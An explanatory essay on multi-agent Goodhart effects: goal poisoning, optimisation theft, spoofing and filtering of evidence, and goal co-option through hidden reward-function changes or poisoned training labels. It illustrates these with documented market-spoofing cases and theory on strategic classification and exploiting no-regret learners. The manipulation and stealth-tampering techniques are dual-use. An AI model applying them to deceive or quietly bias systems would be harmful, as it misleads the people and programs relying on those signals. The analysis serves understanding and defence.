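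A wary victim can reverse O's incentives. *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (2023) models designers whose products people judge from imperfect information. The designer of a good product may make it more complex so that people rely less on their noisy information about it. The designer of a bad product may keep it simple and gamble that errors in that information will make it look better than it is. Confusing design is therefore weak evidence of a bad product when the people judging it allow for the confusion, which V in Manheim's model does not do.

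### The shape of the noise

Normal noise does less harm to V than the database fault that misrated ten kettles. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how the error's tail affects a victim that accepts only options scoring above a threshold. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, the expected goal value of the accepted options approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough, as it is for normal noise, and the goal value has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit.

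O could therefore do more damage with a few enormous errors than with a general increase in variance. Their two results about thresholds also assume that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. An opponent can break this assumption on purpose by relaunching only the kettles he knows to be bad.

### Who can poison a goal

Manheim's examples include chess engines that learn which openings an opponent plays worst. Here y is the type of position. The opponent evaluates every position by the same method, and the engine looks for positions in which that method makes large errors. Manheim also lists "momentum ignition", in which traders make real trades to lure others into buying or selling.

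In his view, simple agents will be manipulated by agents with a more accurate model of their opponent. The equations require only that O know one thing about the options that V doesn't, even if O is worse than V at everything else. Weak players have beaten very strong Go programs this way.

### Optimisation theft

In the model of optimisation theft, V's metric is its goal plus something V doesn't care about. The letter X now stands for that extra part alone, not for the whole reading. O has a goal of its own and selects states by the product of that goal and X:

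M_V = G_V + X

M_O = G_O × X

Manheim and Garrabrant named this formula after Campbell's law. Here V is the regulator and O is the agent, which picks its metric after V does.

Suppose reviewers give extra stars to attractive kettles. G_V is a kettle's lifespan and X is its looks. The seller makes some kettles in his own factory and buys in the rest. He earns more on his own, so G_O is high for those. The product M_O is high when an own-factory kettle is attractive, and also when a bought-in kettle is plain. He therefore gives the attractive designs to his own kettles and the plain ones to those he buys in.

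In the simplest version, each of G_V, X and G_O is either +1 or −1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. O removes the four states in which G_O × X is −1. These remain:

| G_V | X | G_O | M_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

G_O averages zero across the four states, so the filter alone does not benefit O. When V then picks the state with the highest M_V, G_O is always +1. Without the filter, two states would have tied at M_V = 2, and O would have achieved its goal in only one of them. Manheim calls O's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because it doesn't help O until V selects a state.

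O could get the same result more directly by removing every state with G_O = −1, but the product is harder to notice. Half of the remaining kettles are still durable, half are handsome and half come from the seller's own factory. Only the pairing of looks with factory has changed, so an inspector who checked each feature separately would find nothing odd.

With continuous variables, the pattern shows up as a correlation. Let G_V, X and G_O be independent standard normals. Since G_O has mean zero and is independent of everything in V's metric, its correlation with M_O, over any set of states that V picks out by its metric, is

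mean of X / √(mean of X²)

Over all states, the mean of X is zero, so the correlation is zero. Among states with M_V above 2, the mean of X is 1.32 and the mean of X² is 2.32, so the correlation is 1.32 / 1.52 = 0.87. Selecting on M_O therefore gives O almost no information about G_O in general, but a great deal in the states that V will accept.

Both papers let X have any mean μ but say that the correlation over all states is zero, which is true only if μ = 0. If X has mean 1 and variance 1, the correlation is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 before V does anything, so M_O is already a reasonable proxy for G_O. The error matters little, because O can use G_O × (X − μ) instead.

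### What V loses

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the agent's selection makes the metric less useful for the original goal. In the plus-or-minus-1 example it doesn't, because V gets G_V = +1 with or without O's filter. The buyer still gets a durable kettle, and the seller has used her search to fill his factory. By Manheim's definition this isn't a multi-agent failure, since V's behaviour hasn't harmed V's outcome.

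The continuous version shows when the harm begins. Suppose V accepts any state with M_V above 2, and O filters the states beforehand:

| States O keeps | Share of all states | Average G_V in the states V accepts | Average G_O in the states V accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.32 | 0 |
| M_O above 0 | 50% | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| M_O above 1.6 | 5% | 0.90 | 1.47 |

Keeping the states with a positive M_O means keeping those in which G_O and X have the same sign. At every value of X this removes half of the states, so the mix of G_V and X that V faces stays the same. O gains 0.74 and V loses nothing. (V would lose something if the menu were short and O shortened it further. The best of five options by M_V is worth 0.82, against 1.09 for the best of ten. A seller who redesigns his kettles instead of withdrawing them avoids even that.)

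A demanding filter has a different effect. A large product is easier to reach with a large X, positive or negative, so O keeps the states with extreme values of X. X is noise to V, and its variance rises from 1 to about 3 when O keeps only the top twentieth of states. If we treat X as normal, the expected goal at a given reading then falls from half the reading, 1/(1 + 1), to a quarter of it, 1/(1 + 3). This approximation is crude because the filter leaves X in two clusters, one on each side of zero. It gives 0.5 for a reading of 2 and 1 for a reading of 4, while an exact calculation gives about 0.34 and 1.7.

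Capturing V's effort and damaging V's goal are therefore separate harms. In optimisation theft, O can capture all of V's effort without making V worse off, and V starts to lose only when O tries to gain still more. In goal poisoning, by contrast, O gains only by making V worse off, because G_O is −x.

Optimisation theft can be just as hostile if the goals conflict. Let G_O = −G_V in the plus-or-minus-1 example. Only the states in which G_V and X have opposite signs pass O's filter. M_V is zero in all of them, so V can't use it to choose between them and gets its goal half the time instead of every time. Garrabrant assumed such a conflict in the original model, but the formula for optimisation theft doesn't require one, so it also covers cases that do V no harm.

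Manheim's paper gives an example from electricity markets in which somebody does pay. Some grids set producers' output and prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. An owner of power plants or power lines can plan maintenance shutdowns around those criteria to move prices in its favour. According to Manheim, the energy company Enron did this legally. The program still optimises as its designers intended, but the owner gets the benefit.

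The two harms also differ in how a victim could discover them. A buyer who records how long her kettles last will notice goal poisoning, because the results fall far short of the readings. She won't detect a mild optimisation theft from the same records, because her kettles last as long as they would have anyway. To detect it, she would have to look at who profits from what she buys.

### What O needs, and what V can do about it

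| What O needs | In goal poisoning | In optimisation theft | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the metric | V picks the highest X | V's metric rewards X | Hide or vary the metric |
| Influence over the options | O decides how noisy V's options are | O decides which values of X go with which values of G_O | Find options, or measures, that O can't influence |
| The right moment | O acts before V picks | O acts after V settles on a metric and before V picks | Settle on the metric after O has acted |
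| Ignorance on V's part | V doesn't know y | Unnecessary if V doesn't care about G_O | Learn y and discount |

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses most of these defences as ways to stop people from gaming a metric, and notes their drawbacks. Secret metrics tend to leak as people see what earns rewards, and randomised ones can seem unfair. His 2019 paper also cites work on "stealing" models, in which an attacker learns how a system makes decisions. A shop's ranking program returns results to anyone who searches, so its owner can't rely on secrecy for long.

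Choosing the metric afterwards works well against optimisation theft, at least in theory. Suppose the seller has already paired good looks with his own factory, and the buyer then decides to use ratings from a site whose reviewers care about quietness instead. The extra part of her metric is now unrelated to G_O, so G_O again averages zero among her top choices. Manheim warns that people may see such late choices as unfair, that feedback arrives too late to guide anyone, and that whoever makes the choice gains discretion that others can corrupt. The last objection is serious here because it would give O a new target.

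Adding measures helps if O can't influence them all. In the poisoned menu, V could take a second reading of the winner alone, with fresh noise. The second reading would average 0.49, compared with 4.87 for the first. V could detect the problem from that gap, but couldn't work out which option to take. Manheim adds that extra measures don't help if the same trick works on all of them. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't prevent cheating in tests.

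He also recommends limiting maximisation by asking for a good enough score rather than the best. As he warned about quantilizers in his 2019 paper, this doesn't stop an exploitative opponent, and in both models here it makes V worse off. In the poisoned menu, picking at random from the top three readings instead of taking the highest lowers V's result from 0.49 to 0.34. In the plus-or-minus-1 version of optimisation theft, a victim that accepts any state with M_V of at least zero can pick from three, and the averages for O and V both fall from 1 to a third.

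## False evidence, hidden evidence and rewritten rewards: the models and the market cases

In input spoofing and filtering, the fourth of Manheim's five modes, the opponent O plants or hides evidence. In goal co-option, the fifth, O uses its control of a system that the victim V runs on or relies on. Both modes let O do more than influence V's options.

### Fake reviews, bait and missing reviews

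Manheim models spoofing with a victim, V, that learns from public data. V observes events, works out which actions bring rewards, and acts accordingly. Another agent, O, can also generate events, and V learns from them as if they were genuine.

False evidence about one product can change how a learning agent judges other products. Suppose a shopping program is learning which features of reviews predict a good kettle. It has 100 reviews with photos and 100 without, and half of each group are favourable, so it ignores photos. A seller then posts 100 fake favourable reviews, all with photos. Now 150 of the 200 photo reviews are favourable, and the program starts to prefer any kettle whose reviews have photos, including kettles from other sellers.

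In active learning, the learner chooses which data to look at, so O can bait it. Manheim's examples are honeypots (decoys built to attract a victim) and Sybil attacks (one party posing as many). Suppose 50 of a shop's 10,000 reviews are fake. A program that reads 50 reviews at random will usually see none of the fakes. If it instead picks the 50 most detailed reviews, and the seller knows this and makes his fakes the most detailed, every review it reads may be fake.

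Filtering needs no lies at all. Suppose 100 people buy a kettle and review it honestly. Sixty give it 5 stars, and 40, whose kettles broke, give it 1 star. The average is 3.4, and a rival kettle averages 3.8. The seller then offers refunds to unhappy customers who withdraw their reviews, and 30 of them accept. The average of the remaining 70 is

(60 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 70 = 4.43

so the worse kettle now looks better than its rival. To get the same average by spoofing, the seller would have to add 180 fake 5-star reviews to the original 100.

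With 10,000 buyers instead of 100 and the same proportion of complaints withdrawn, the average would still be 4.43, and the buyer would have more confidence in it. Knowing how many kettles the seller sold would help. With 30 of 100 reviews missing, the true average could be anywhere from 3.4, if all the missing reviews gave 1 star, to 4.6, if they all gave 5. The rival's 3.8 is within that range, so the buyer would know that she can't tell which kettle is better. This is only a partial defence, because many satisfied customers never write reviews either.

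Manheim gives both attacks on rating systems as examples but documents no particular case. He adds that filtering can work where O can't generate arbitrary false data. For instance, a shop that accepts reviews only from people who bought the product keeps out most fake praise but does nothing about missing complaints.

False evidence (spoofing) can be hard to tell apart from hidden evidence (filtering). In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim described as spoofing a scheme in which traders arrange two transactions that cancel out but report only one. The reported transaction did take place, so the scheme could equally be called filtering. A defence that checks whether each report is true would miss it.

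### When the opponent has access

Manheim divides goal co-option into three models. In the simplest, O modifies V's reward function, and the change needn't be large. Suppose a shopping program picks the kettle with the highest rating, and the top ten are within 0.1 stars of one another. If an intruder adds a hidden bonus of 0.15 stars for one brand, a kettle of that brand will come first whenever it is among the ten. The program will still reject bad kettles, so an ordinary test may not reveal the bonus. Manheim warns that slight changes to a reward function may have no obvious effect until after deployment.

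O can also intercept V's output. The program picks the right kettle, but O changes the order before it reaches the shop. V's goal, data and reasoning are all sound, so inspecting V alone would reveal no fault.

In the remaining model, O alters the stored data or labels that V uses. A label is the recorded right answer for a training example, such as "broke within a year". Manheim cites work by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in which changing a limited number of training labels could severely damage the performance of a support vector machine, a type of program that learns to sort cases into categories.

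An attacker with access to the system can rewrite genuine records after they come in, while a spoofer has to get false evidence accepted through the same channel as everyone else's. Manheim thinks that rewriting records may leave less obvious traces than submitting false data. He also expects insecure computers to attract attackers, because breaking in may take much less effort than fooling the system. An intruder who changes nothing can still observe how V makes decisions and use that knowledge in other attacks, including goal poisoning.

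### Real trades and false orders

Manheim uses financial markets to distinguish spoofing from adversarial optimisation, the category that includes goal poisoning. Momentum ignition can be either, depending on how the trader lures others. If he uses real trades, his victims misinterpret an actual change in the market, and Manheim classes this as adversarial optimisation. If he posts orders that he plans to cancel, he is supplying false evidence, which is spoofing.

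Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately worked out how the pricing algorithm of Timber Hill, a US broker, responded to purchases. According to the shipping news outlet TradeWinds, the algorithm failed to distinguish between large and small trades. The traders could push up the algorithm's price with real purchases of smaller and smaller lots of thinly traded shares, then sell at a profit.

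Suppose the algorithm raises its price by 0.1 kroner after every purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner and then makes nine purchases of one share each, which brings the price to 101. If he can sell everything at that price, he makes about 1,000 kroner, almost all of it on the first purchase. The algorithm treats every purchase as a sign of demand, even though nine of the ten were for a single share costing about 100 kroner.

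The two men made about $50,000. A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences. Norway's Supreme Court eventually cleared them by three votes to two. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that the court considered their actions fully transparent.

Courts have been much less tolerant of false orders. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who traded the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. To settle the case, he admitted the findings in the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016).

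Sarao's victims compared the buy and sell orders in the order book, the public list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. If sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders, traders may expect the price to fall, and many use automated systems that look for these imbalances. Sarao used a program to place very large sell orders slightly above the current price and keep moving them so nobody would accept them. Other traders reacted to the apparent supply, the price dropped, and he traded at the artificial price.

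Over several years, the program placed 19,888 of these orders, and fewer than one in 200 led to even a partial trade. While it was running, Sarao's genuine orders made at least 1.7 times as much profit per contract as they did when he had no false orders in the market. He made about $12.9 million from this program and two other spoofing methods. The court ordered him to give up that sum and pay a $25.7 million penalty, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In a separate criminal case, he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016) reported.

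JPMorgan's traders did this on a larger scale. The CFTC (2020) found that between 2008 and 2016 they placed hundreds of thousands of orders for precious-metal and US Treasury futures that they intended to cancel. The bank failed to stop them even though its surveillance had raised alerts. It had to pay $920.2 million, made up of $311.7 million in restitution, $172.0 million in disgorged profits and a $436.4 million penalty. If the first two sums reflect what other traders lost and what the bank gained, the victims lost about $1.80 for every dollar the bank made. *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case* (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020) reports that the case involved 15 traders and that the bank admitted wrongdoing.

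Spoofing continued after these penalties. The FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $200k fine on Brett Falloon and Flatiron Futures Traders* describes spoofing from May to December 2022 in E-mini markets, including the one Sarao had spoofed.

Paul Walter, a bond trader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch in London, is a harder case to classify. His victims were firms whose algorithms tracked the best available bid for Dutch government bonds. The *Final Notice* (2017) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives a second-by-second account of his trades. On 3 July 2014, the best bid for one bond was €143.170. Walter, who wanted to sell, bid €143.202 for the smallest amount the platform allowed. Within about a second, another firm raised its bid from €143.167 to €143.199. Walter sold that firm €5 million of the bond at €143.199, then cancelled his own bid. The FCA put his profit on this sale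 at €1,540.

An order can be false even if other traders can accept it. Traders occasionally accepted Sarao's false orders, and someone twice accepted Walter's bid. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes. By that definition Walter's bids were false, since he was bidding for bonds he wanted to sell. The FCA nevertheless concluded that he had been negligent and hadn't meant to commit market abuse. It fined him £60,090 for 12 instances that had made €22,000.

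A victim usually can't observe intent, but it can observe whether a trade took place. A system that ignored the order book and counted only completed trades would have been safe from Sarao's unfilled orders, at least until the price moved. That wouldn't have protected it from Larsen and Veiby, whose purchases were all real. To resist them, Timber Hill's algorithm needed a metric that gave less weight to tiny purchases.

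The distinction between real and false signals also applies in electricity markets, the setting of Manheim's Enron example. If an owner actually shuts a plant for maintenance when that will raise prices, the grid's program receives accurate data, so this is adversarial optimisation. Reporting capacity that doesn't exist would be spoofing.

### The Flash Crash

Sarao was also active on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, when US share and futures prices plunged within minutes. His program ran for more than four hours that day. For about two hours, his false orders made up between 20% and 29% of the sell orders visible in the E-mini order book. When he switched the program off at 2:40 p.m. New York time, his false orders almost equalled all the buy orders combined. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance, but not causing the crash.

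The worst came about five minutes later, and another program contributed heavily to it. A large investor had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m., according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. As volume rose, the program sent more sell orders, according to CNNMoney (2010).

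High volume often means that a market can absorb a large sale, but this time much of it came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume would lead to the sale of about 2,430 more contracts, roughly twelve times the number those traders had added.

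The 9% rule could fail in this way without anyone knowing about it. In Manheim's scheme, that part of the crash looks like accidental steering, since the traders' ordinary activity pushed volume into a range where it no longer measured demand. Sarao's part was spoofing. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit".

### A $23.7 million book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a case with no opponent, though one could easily have joined in. The biologist Michael Eisen was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the only two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each.

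Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin. After each full round, a price had changed by a factor of

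0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

or about 27% a day. At that rate, it takes only 51 days to get from $134.97 to $23,698,655.93. The second figure was the peak, on 18 April 2011. The first was bordeebook's price after profnath dropped its own to $106.23 the next day, apparently because someone had finally noticed.

Each seller used the other's price to judge what the book should cost. Both pricing rules may have worked against ordinary competitors, but they had no upper limit. Comparing the resulting prices with the price of a used copy would have revealed the problem within weeks. Manheim lists this under accidental steering, as an example of runaway dynamics.

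He also cites commenters on Eisen's post who suggested abusing such bots to get discounts. If a bot always undercuts the cheapest rival and has no minimum price, an opponent could list a copy for $10 without meaning to sell it, wait for the bot to drop its price to $9.98, and buy the bot's copy. This would be spoofing, because the $10 listing is false evidence. Eisen wrote that he and his friends had thought about ways to exploit the two sellers' predictability, but he didn't report that anyone had done it.

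### What a learning victim would change

The Amazon bots, the selling program and Timber Hill's algorithm all followed fixed rules. The same trick can work against a fixed rule indefinitely, and an opponent can work out the rule by experiment. Larsen, quoted by Information Age, said of Timber Hill's system, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves". An algorithm that learned from its losses might have stopped responding to tiny purchases.

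Sarao took that possibility seriously. He asked a programmer to make it easy to vary the size of his orders because people would otherwise recognise the pattern, "rendering my spoofing pointless". But the JPMorgan traders spoofed for at least eight years in markets full of professionals who could learn and had good reason to. Learning is hard partly because traders often can't tell whose orders they are looking at. The E-mini order book showed only the total at each price, and the bond platform that Walter used was anonymous.

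Learning can also make the damage last longer. When Walter cancelled a bid, prices returned to where they would have been, and the algorithms that had followed him performed no worse than before. In Manheim's spoofing model, V learns from the false events, so it may keep making mistakes after O has left. The market cases include no examples of this harm. Manheim's evidence for it comes from computer science research, including Wang and Chaudhuri's work on poisoning the data of systems that learn continuously.

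The cases also don't show how common exploitation is, since enforcement records include only the people regulators caught. Successful traders have little reason to describe their methods, and Manheim, who had worked on policy for high-frequency trading, found it very hard to get any details from them. In 2019 he called the failures seen so far "minimally disruptive" and expected worse ones as agents became more sophisticated. We can't tell from the market cases whether he was right to expect worse, because the best-documented automated victims were so simple.

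## 2016-2025: the theory of gaming a rule and exploiting a learner

The two Norwegian traders had to work out Timber Hill's pricing rule by experiment. Other rules, such as a school's admission criteria, are public from the start. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modelled how people respond to a published rule and how its designer can allow for this.

### The pass mark

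"Strategic Classification" (2016) opens with the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to succeed, so the number of books at home helps predict success. Once parents know that the school counts books, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, which is a rule that accepts or rejects each case. A player called Contestant sees the rule and can change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify people by the features they started with. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

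Suppose a school wants to admit pupils whose true score is at least 10. Faking a point takes 1 unit of effort, and admission is worth 2 units to each pupil. If the school sets the pass mark at 10, a pupil with a true score of 9 fakes one point and comes out ahead by 1 unit. Everyone above 8 gets in. A pupil at exactly 8 would gain nothing overall by faking, and Hardt and colleagues assume that such a pupil doesn't bother. If the school sets the mark at 12 instead, everyone above 10 gets in and nobody below 10 does. A pupil at exactly 10 just misses, so a mark of 11.99 would be slightly better.

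The school's decisions are now accurate, but some pupils who deserve a place have to fake points to get it. A pupil with a true score of 11, for example, has to fake one point. If true scores between 10 and 12 are evenly spread, pupils in that range fake an average of one point each. Jury's payoff counts only accuracy, so the school in this model has no reason to reduce this burden.

Raising the mark works because everyone faces the same cost of faking a point. Suppose some pupils can fake a point at a cost of 0.5, so faking up to 4 points is worthwhile for them. A mark of 12 then admits any of them with a true score of at least 8. A mark of 14 would keep out those with true scores below 10, but it would also exclude other pupils with true scores between 10 and 12. If the school can't tell the two groups apart, no single mark is right for both. Unseen differences cause the same difficulty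 in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

The main positive result of Hardt and colleagues is for "separable" costs, where moving from features x to features y costs

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂(y) is the cost of having features y, and c₁(x) is the credit for starting at x. In the books example, both are the price of the books. A Contestant who wants to be accepted looks for the features with the lowest c₂ that Jury accepts, and he can switch to them if his credit is high enough. Any rule Jury publishes therefore ends up accepting exactly those Contestants whose c₁ is above some threshold. Jury only has to find the best threshold, which makes learning easy even when the thing it wants to predict is very complicated.

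The result is close to the best Jury can do against people who game the rule, but that may not be very good. If a school judges only by books, all it can choose is how many books a family must start with.

When the costs of gaming have a less simple structure, finding even a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every case unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data about review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Removing a link to malware makes a spam message harder to catch but defeats its purpose, and their cost function roughly reflected such losses. Their method classified more accurately than a standard support vector machine, even with only a little gaming and with errors in the assumed costs. The spammers' responses came from the model, so the test doesn't show how real spammers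 would have reacted.

### Learning the mark from last year's pupils

A school that doesn't know how hard it is to fake a result might post a cutoff mark, look at the results and adjust the cutoff each year. Researchers call this kind of problem performative prediction, because using a prediction changes the data being predicted. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case.

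The school can stop adjusting its mark too early. Suppose it posts 11.5 and true scores are evenly spread. Everyone between 9.5 and 11.5 fakes up to exactly 11.5, and three-quarters of them deserve a place. The school can't find a better mark from that year's data. A higher one would have turned away everyone at 11.5, most of whom deserved a place, and a lower one would have admitted the same pupils and possibly some worse ones. The mark is "stable", meaning it is the best rule for the data it produces. A mark of 12 would still be better, because the pupils between 9.5 and 10 would give up, but the school can't see this in its data.

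The school could anticipate how pupils would respond to marks it hasn't tried, but in general that is also hard. The 2026 work proves that, unless another standard conjecture is false, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve.

### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat every change people make in response to a rule as gaming, but some changes could be real improvements, as when a family that buys books also reads them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies when a rule leads people to improve and when it leads them to game the rule.

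Suppose a shop ranks kettles by a weighted average of their star rating and their repair record. A manufacturer has money to spend, and each €1,000 buys one of three things. Better parts raise both measures by 3 points. Fake reviews raise the rating by 4. Hushing up repairs raises the repair record by 4. If the rating has weight w and the repair record 1 − w, the gains in the ranking score are

better parts: 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3

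fake reviews: 4w

hushed-up repairs: 4(1 − w)

If the shop uses the rating alone (w = 1), fake reviews are the best investment. If it combines the two measures with w between 1/4 and 3/4, making better parts is the best investment, even though each measure is easy to game on its own.

Now suppose that each trick raises its measure by 7 points instead of 4. A manufacturer who splits €1,000 evenly between the two tricks gains 3.5 points on each measure, which beats better parts on both. Changing the weights can't help, because the trick for the more heavily weighted measure always earns at least 3.5 points, more than better parts earn. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this obstacle is general. If people can improve their measured features by shifting effort from what the evaluator wants to something else, any incentive for the effort the evaluator wants will lead them to make that shift.

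Some models of strategic classification assume that agents know the rule and always benefit from a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) changes both assumptions. It studies pass-or-fail rules, under which a manufacturer who is confident of passing has no reason to buy better parts. It also allows for people misunderstanding the rule, or how their efforts affect the features the rule uses.

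### Four ways to make gaming less attractive

The kettle maker's choice also shows how much the four strategies in Manheim's work on metrics can help a designer: diversification, randomisation, secrecy and choosing the metric afterwards.

Adding the repair record to the rating is an example of diversification. Manheim argues for it mainly because anything a metric leaves out has a weight of zero. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them would help. But the designer has to work out how people could game each new measure, and a long list of measures makes it harder for the people being measured to see what they should aim for.

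The shop could randomise by announcing that it will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which of the two measures to rank kettles by. If tricks are worth 4 points, a manufacturer expects 3 points from better parts and 2 from either trick, the same as if both measures had equal weight. The shop saves the cost of collecting the other measure. Manheim notes that random weights seem unfair and fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

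A secret metric has the same effect as long as the manufacturer doesn't know which measure counts. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for metrics used once and then replaced, like exam papers. If a metric stays in use, managers who benefit from good results have a reason to reveal it. People also need to know the goal, or the rewards will seem arbitrary and won't motivate anyone. Hardt and colleagues add that regulation sometimes requires openness.

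A designer can also reveal part of the rule, as in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). Suppose the school has to use a pass mark of 10 but tells pupils only that it is either 10 or 14, which they consider equally likely. Pupils now think faking a score of 10 has only a half chance of getting them admitted, so it is worth 1 to them instead of 2. As a result, the school admits everyone above 9 instead of everyone above 8. Pupils just below 14 also fake a little, to be safe. Next year's pupils will know the mark is 10, unless the school changes it. Choosing which possible rules to mention is NP-hard if pupils can start with any beliefs about them.

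The shop could instead wait until the manufacturer has spent his money, then set the weights or discard a measure that someone has gamed. Manheim suggests fixing most of the metric in advance and leaving only these details open. Someone with no stake in the result should decide them, or the shop should settle them by a lottery whose terms it has already announced.

All four strategies fail when each trick is worth 7 points. A manufacturer who splits his money between the tricks then does better on both measures than an honest one, so he doesn't need to know which measure the shop will use. The shop then has to make the tricks more expensive, for example by accepting reviews only from verified buyers.

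### Why asking for less doesn't help

Manheim warns that limits on optimisation, such as quantilisers, don't stop an exploiter, and the pass mark example supports this. A pass mark is such a limit because the school accepts anyone good enough instead of looking for the best. Pupils who game it aim for exactly that mark, and the school responded by demanding more.

A quantiliser at least makes exploitation more expensive. Suppose a shopping program chooses among 1,000 kettles, and a seller adds one listing with a false top rating. A program that always takes the highest rating will buy his kettle, whereas a quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth will buy it about once in 100 times. If he adds 100 such listings, he has 100 of the top 110 kettles out of 1,100, and his chance rises to 91%. Manheim is right if false listings cost almost nothing, but the quantiliser may deter the seller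 if each one is expensive.

### A buyer with no regrets

A program that learns from experience can be exploited, as a fixed rule can. The theory of learning in games studies a "learner" that plays the same game many times against an "optimiser" that knows how the learner learns. The learner corresponds to the victim in the earlier models and the optimiser to the opponent, although the learner doesn't always lose.

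The usual standard for a learner is regret. After T rounds,

regret = total payoff of the best single action − total payoff of the learner

where the best single action is the one that would have earned most if the learner had played it in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. A no-regret algorithm keeps this small enough that the average regret per round tends to zero, whatever the opponent does. Many common no-regret algorithms are also "mean-based": they nearly always play an action whose running total is at or near the top.

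*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a buyer who is a no-regret learner and whose valuation of the item varies from round to round. The seller can always earn at least as much per round as from the best possible one-off sale. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can earn much more, and his revenue can approach the full value of the goods to the buyer.

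Suppose a firm's purchasing program decides each day whether to order a kettle, and sees the price only on the invoice. A kettle is worth 1 to the firm on half the days, 2 on a quarter and 4 on the remaining quarter, so it is worth 2 on average. A seller who charges the same price every day can earn at most 1 a day on average, because a kettle sells every day at a price of 1, on half the days at 2, and on a quarter at 4.

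For each of the three valuations, the program keeps a running total of what it would have gained by ordering every day at that valuation. It orders if the total for today's valuation is above zero. The seller gives kettles away for 900 days and then charges 40.

| Kettle's worth that day | Total after 900 free days | Fall per day at a price of 40 | Days until the program stops ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
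| 1 | 900 | 39 | 23 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 38 | 47 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 36 | 100 |

Over the last 100 days, the seller takes in about 1,930 on average, while a fixed price would have earned him 1,000 over all 1,000 days. The program has almost no regret, because at each valuation it did as well as it would have by never ordering, and ordering every day would not have been better.

The program's mistake was to keep paying 40 a day at a valuation of 4 for 77 days after it had stopped doing so at a valuation of 1. It would have done far better by stopping at the same time. Braverman and colleagues proved that a no-regret buyer can hold the seller to roughly the best one-off revenue. Their proof requires a buyer with a high valuation to do at least as well as it would by copying its own behaviour at a lower one. In the example, a program that met this requirement would stop ordering after 23 days at every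 valuation, and the seller would take in about 920, less than a fixed price would have earned.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended these results from auctions to two-player games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V, the most an optimiser can get by publicly committing to a strategy, which may be random. The learner then chooses its best response, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. V is never less than what the optimiser gets in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

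An optimiser can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner, under the mild assumption that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The optimiser plays the committed strategy, adjusted slightly to break ties, until the learner finds its best response. Deng and colleagues then asked when the optimiser can get more than V.

In their example, the optimiser plays Top or Bottom, and the learner plays Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second:

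| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.1 is a stand-in for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.)

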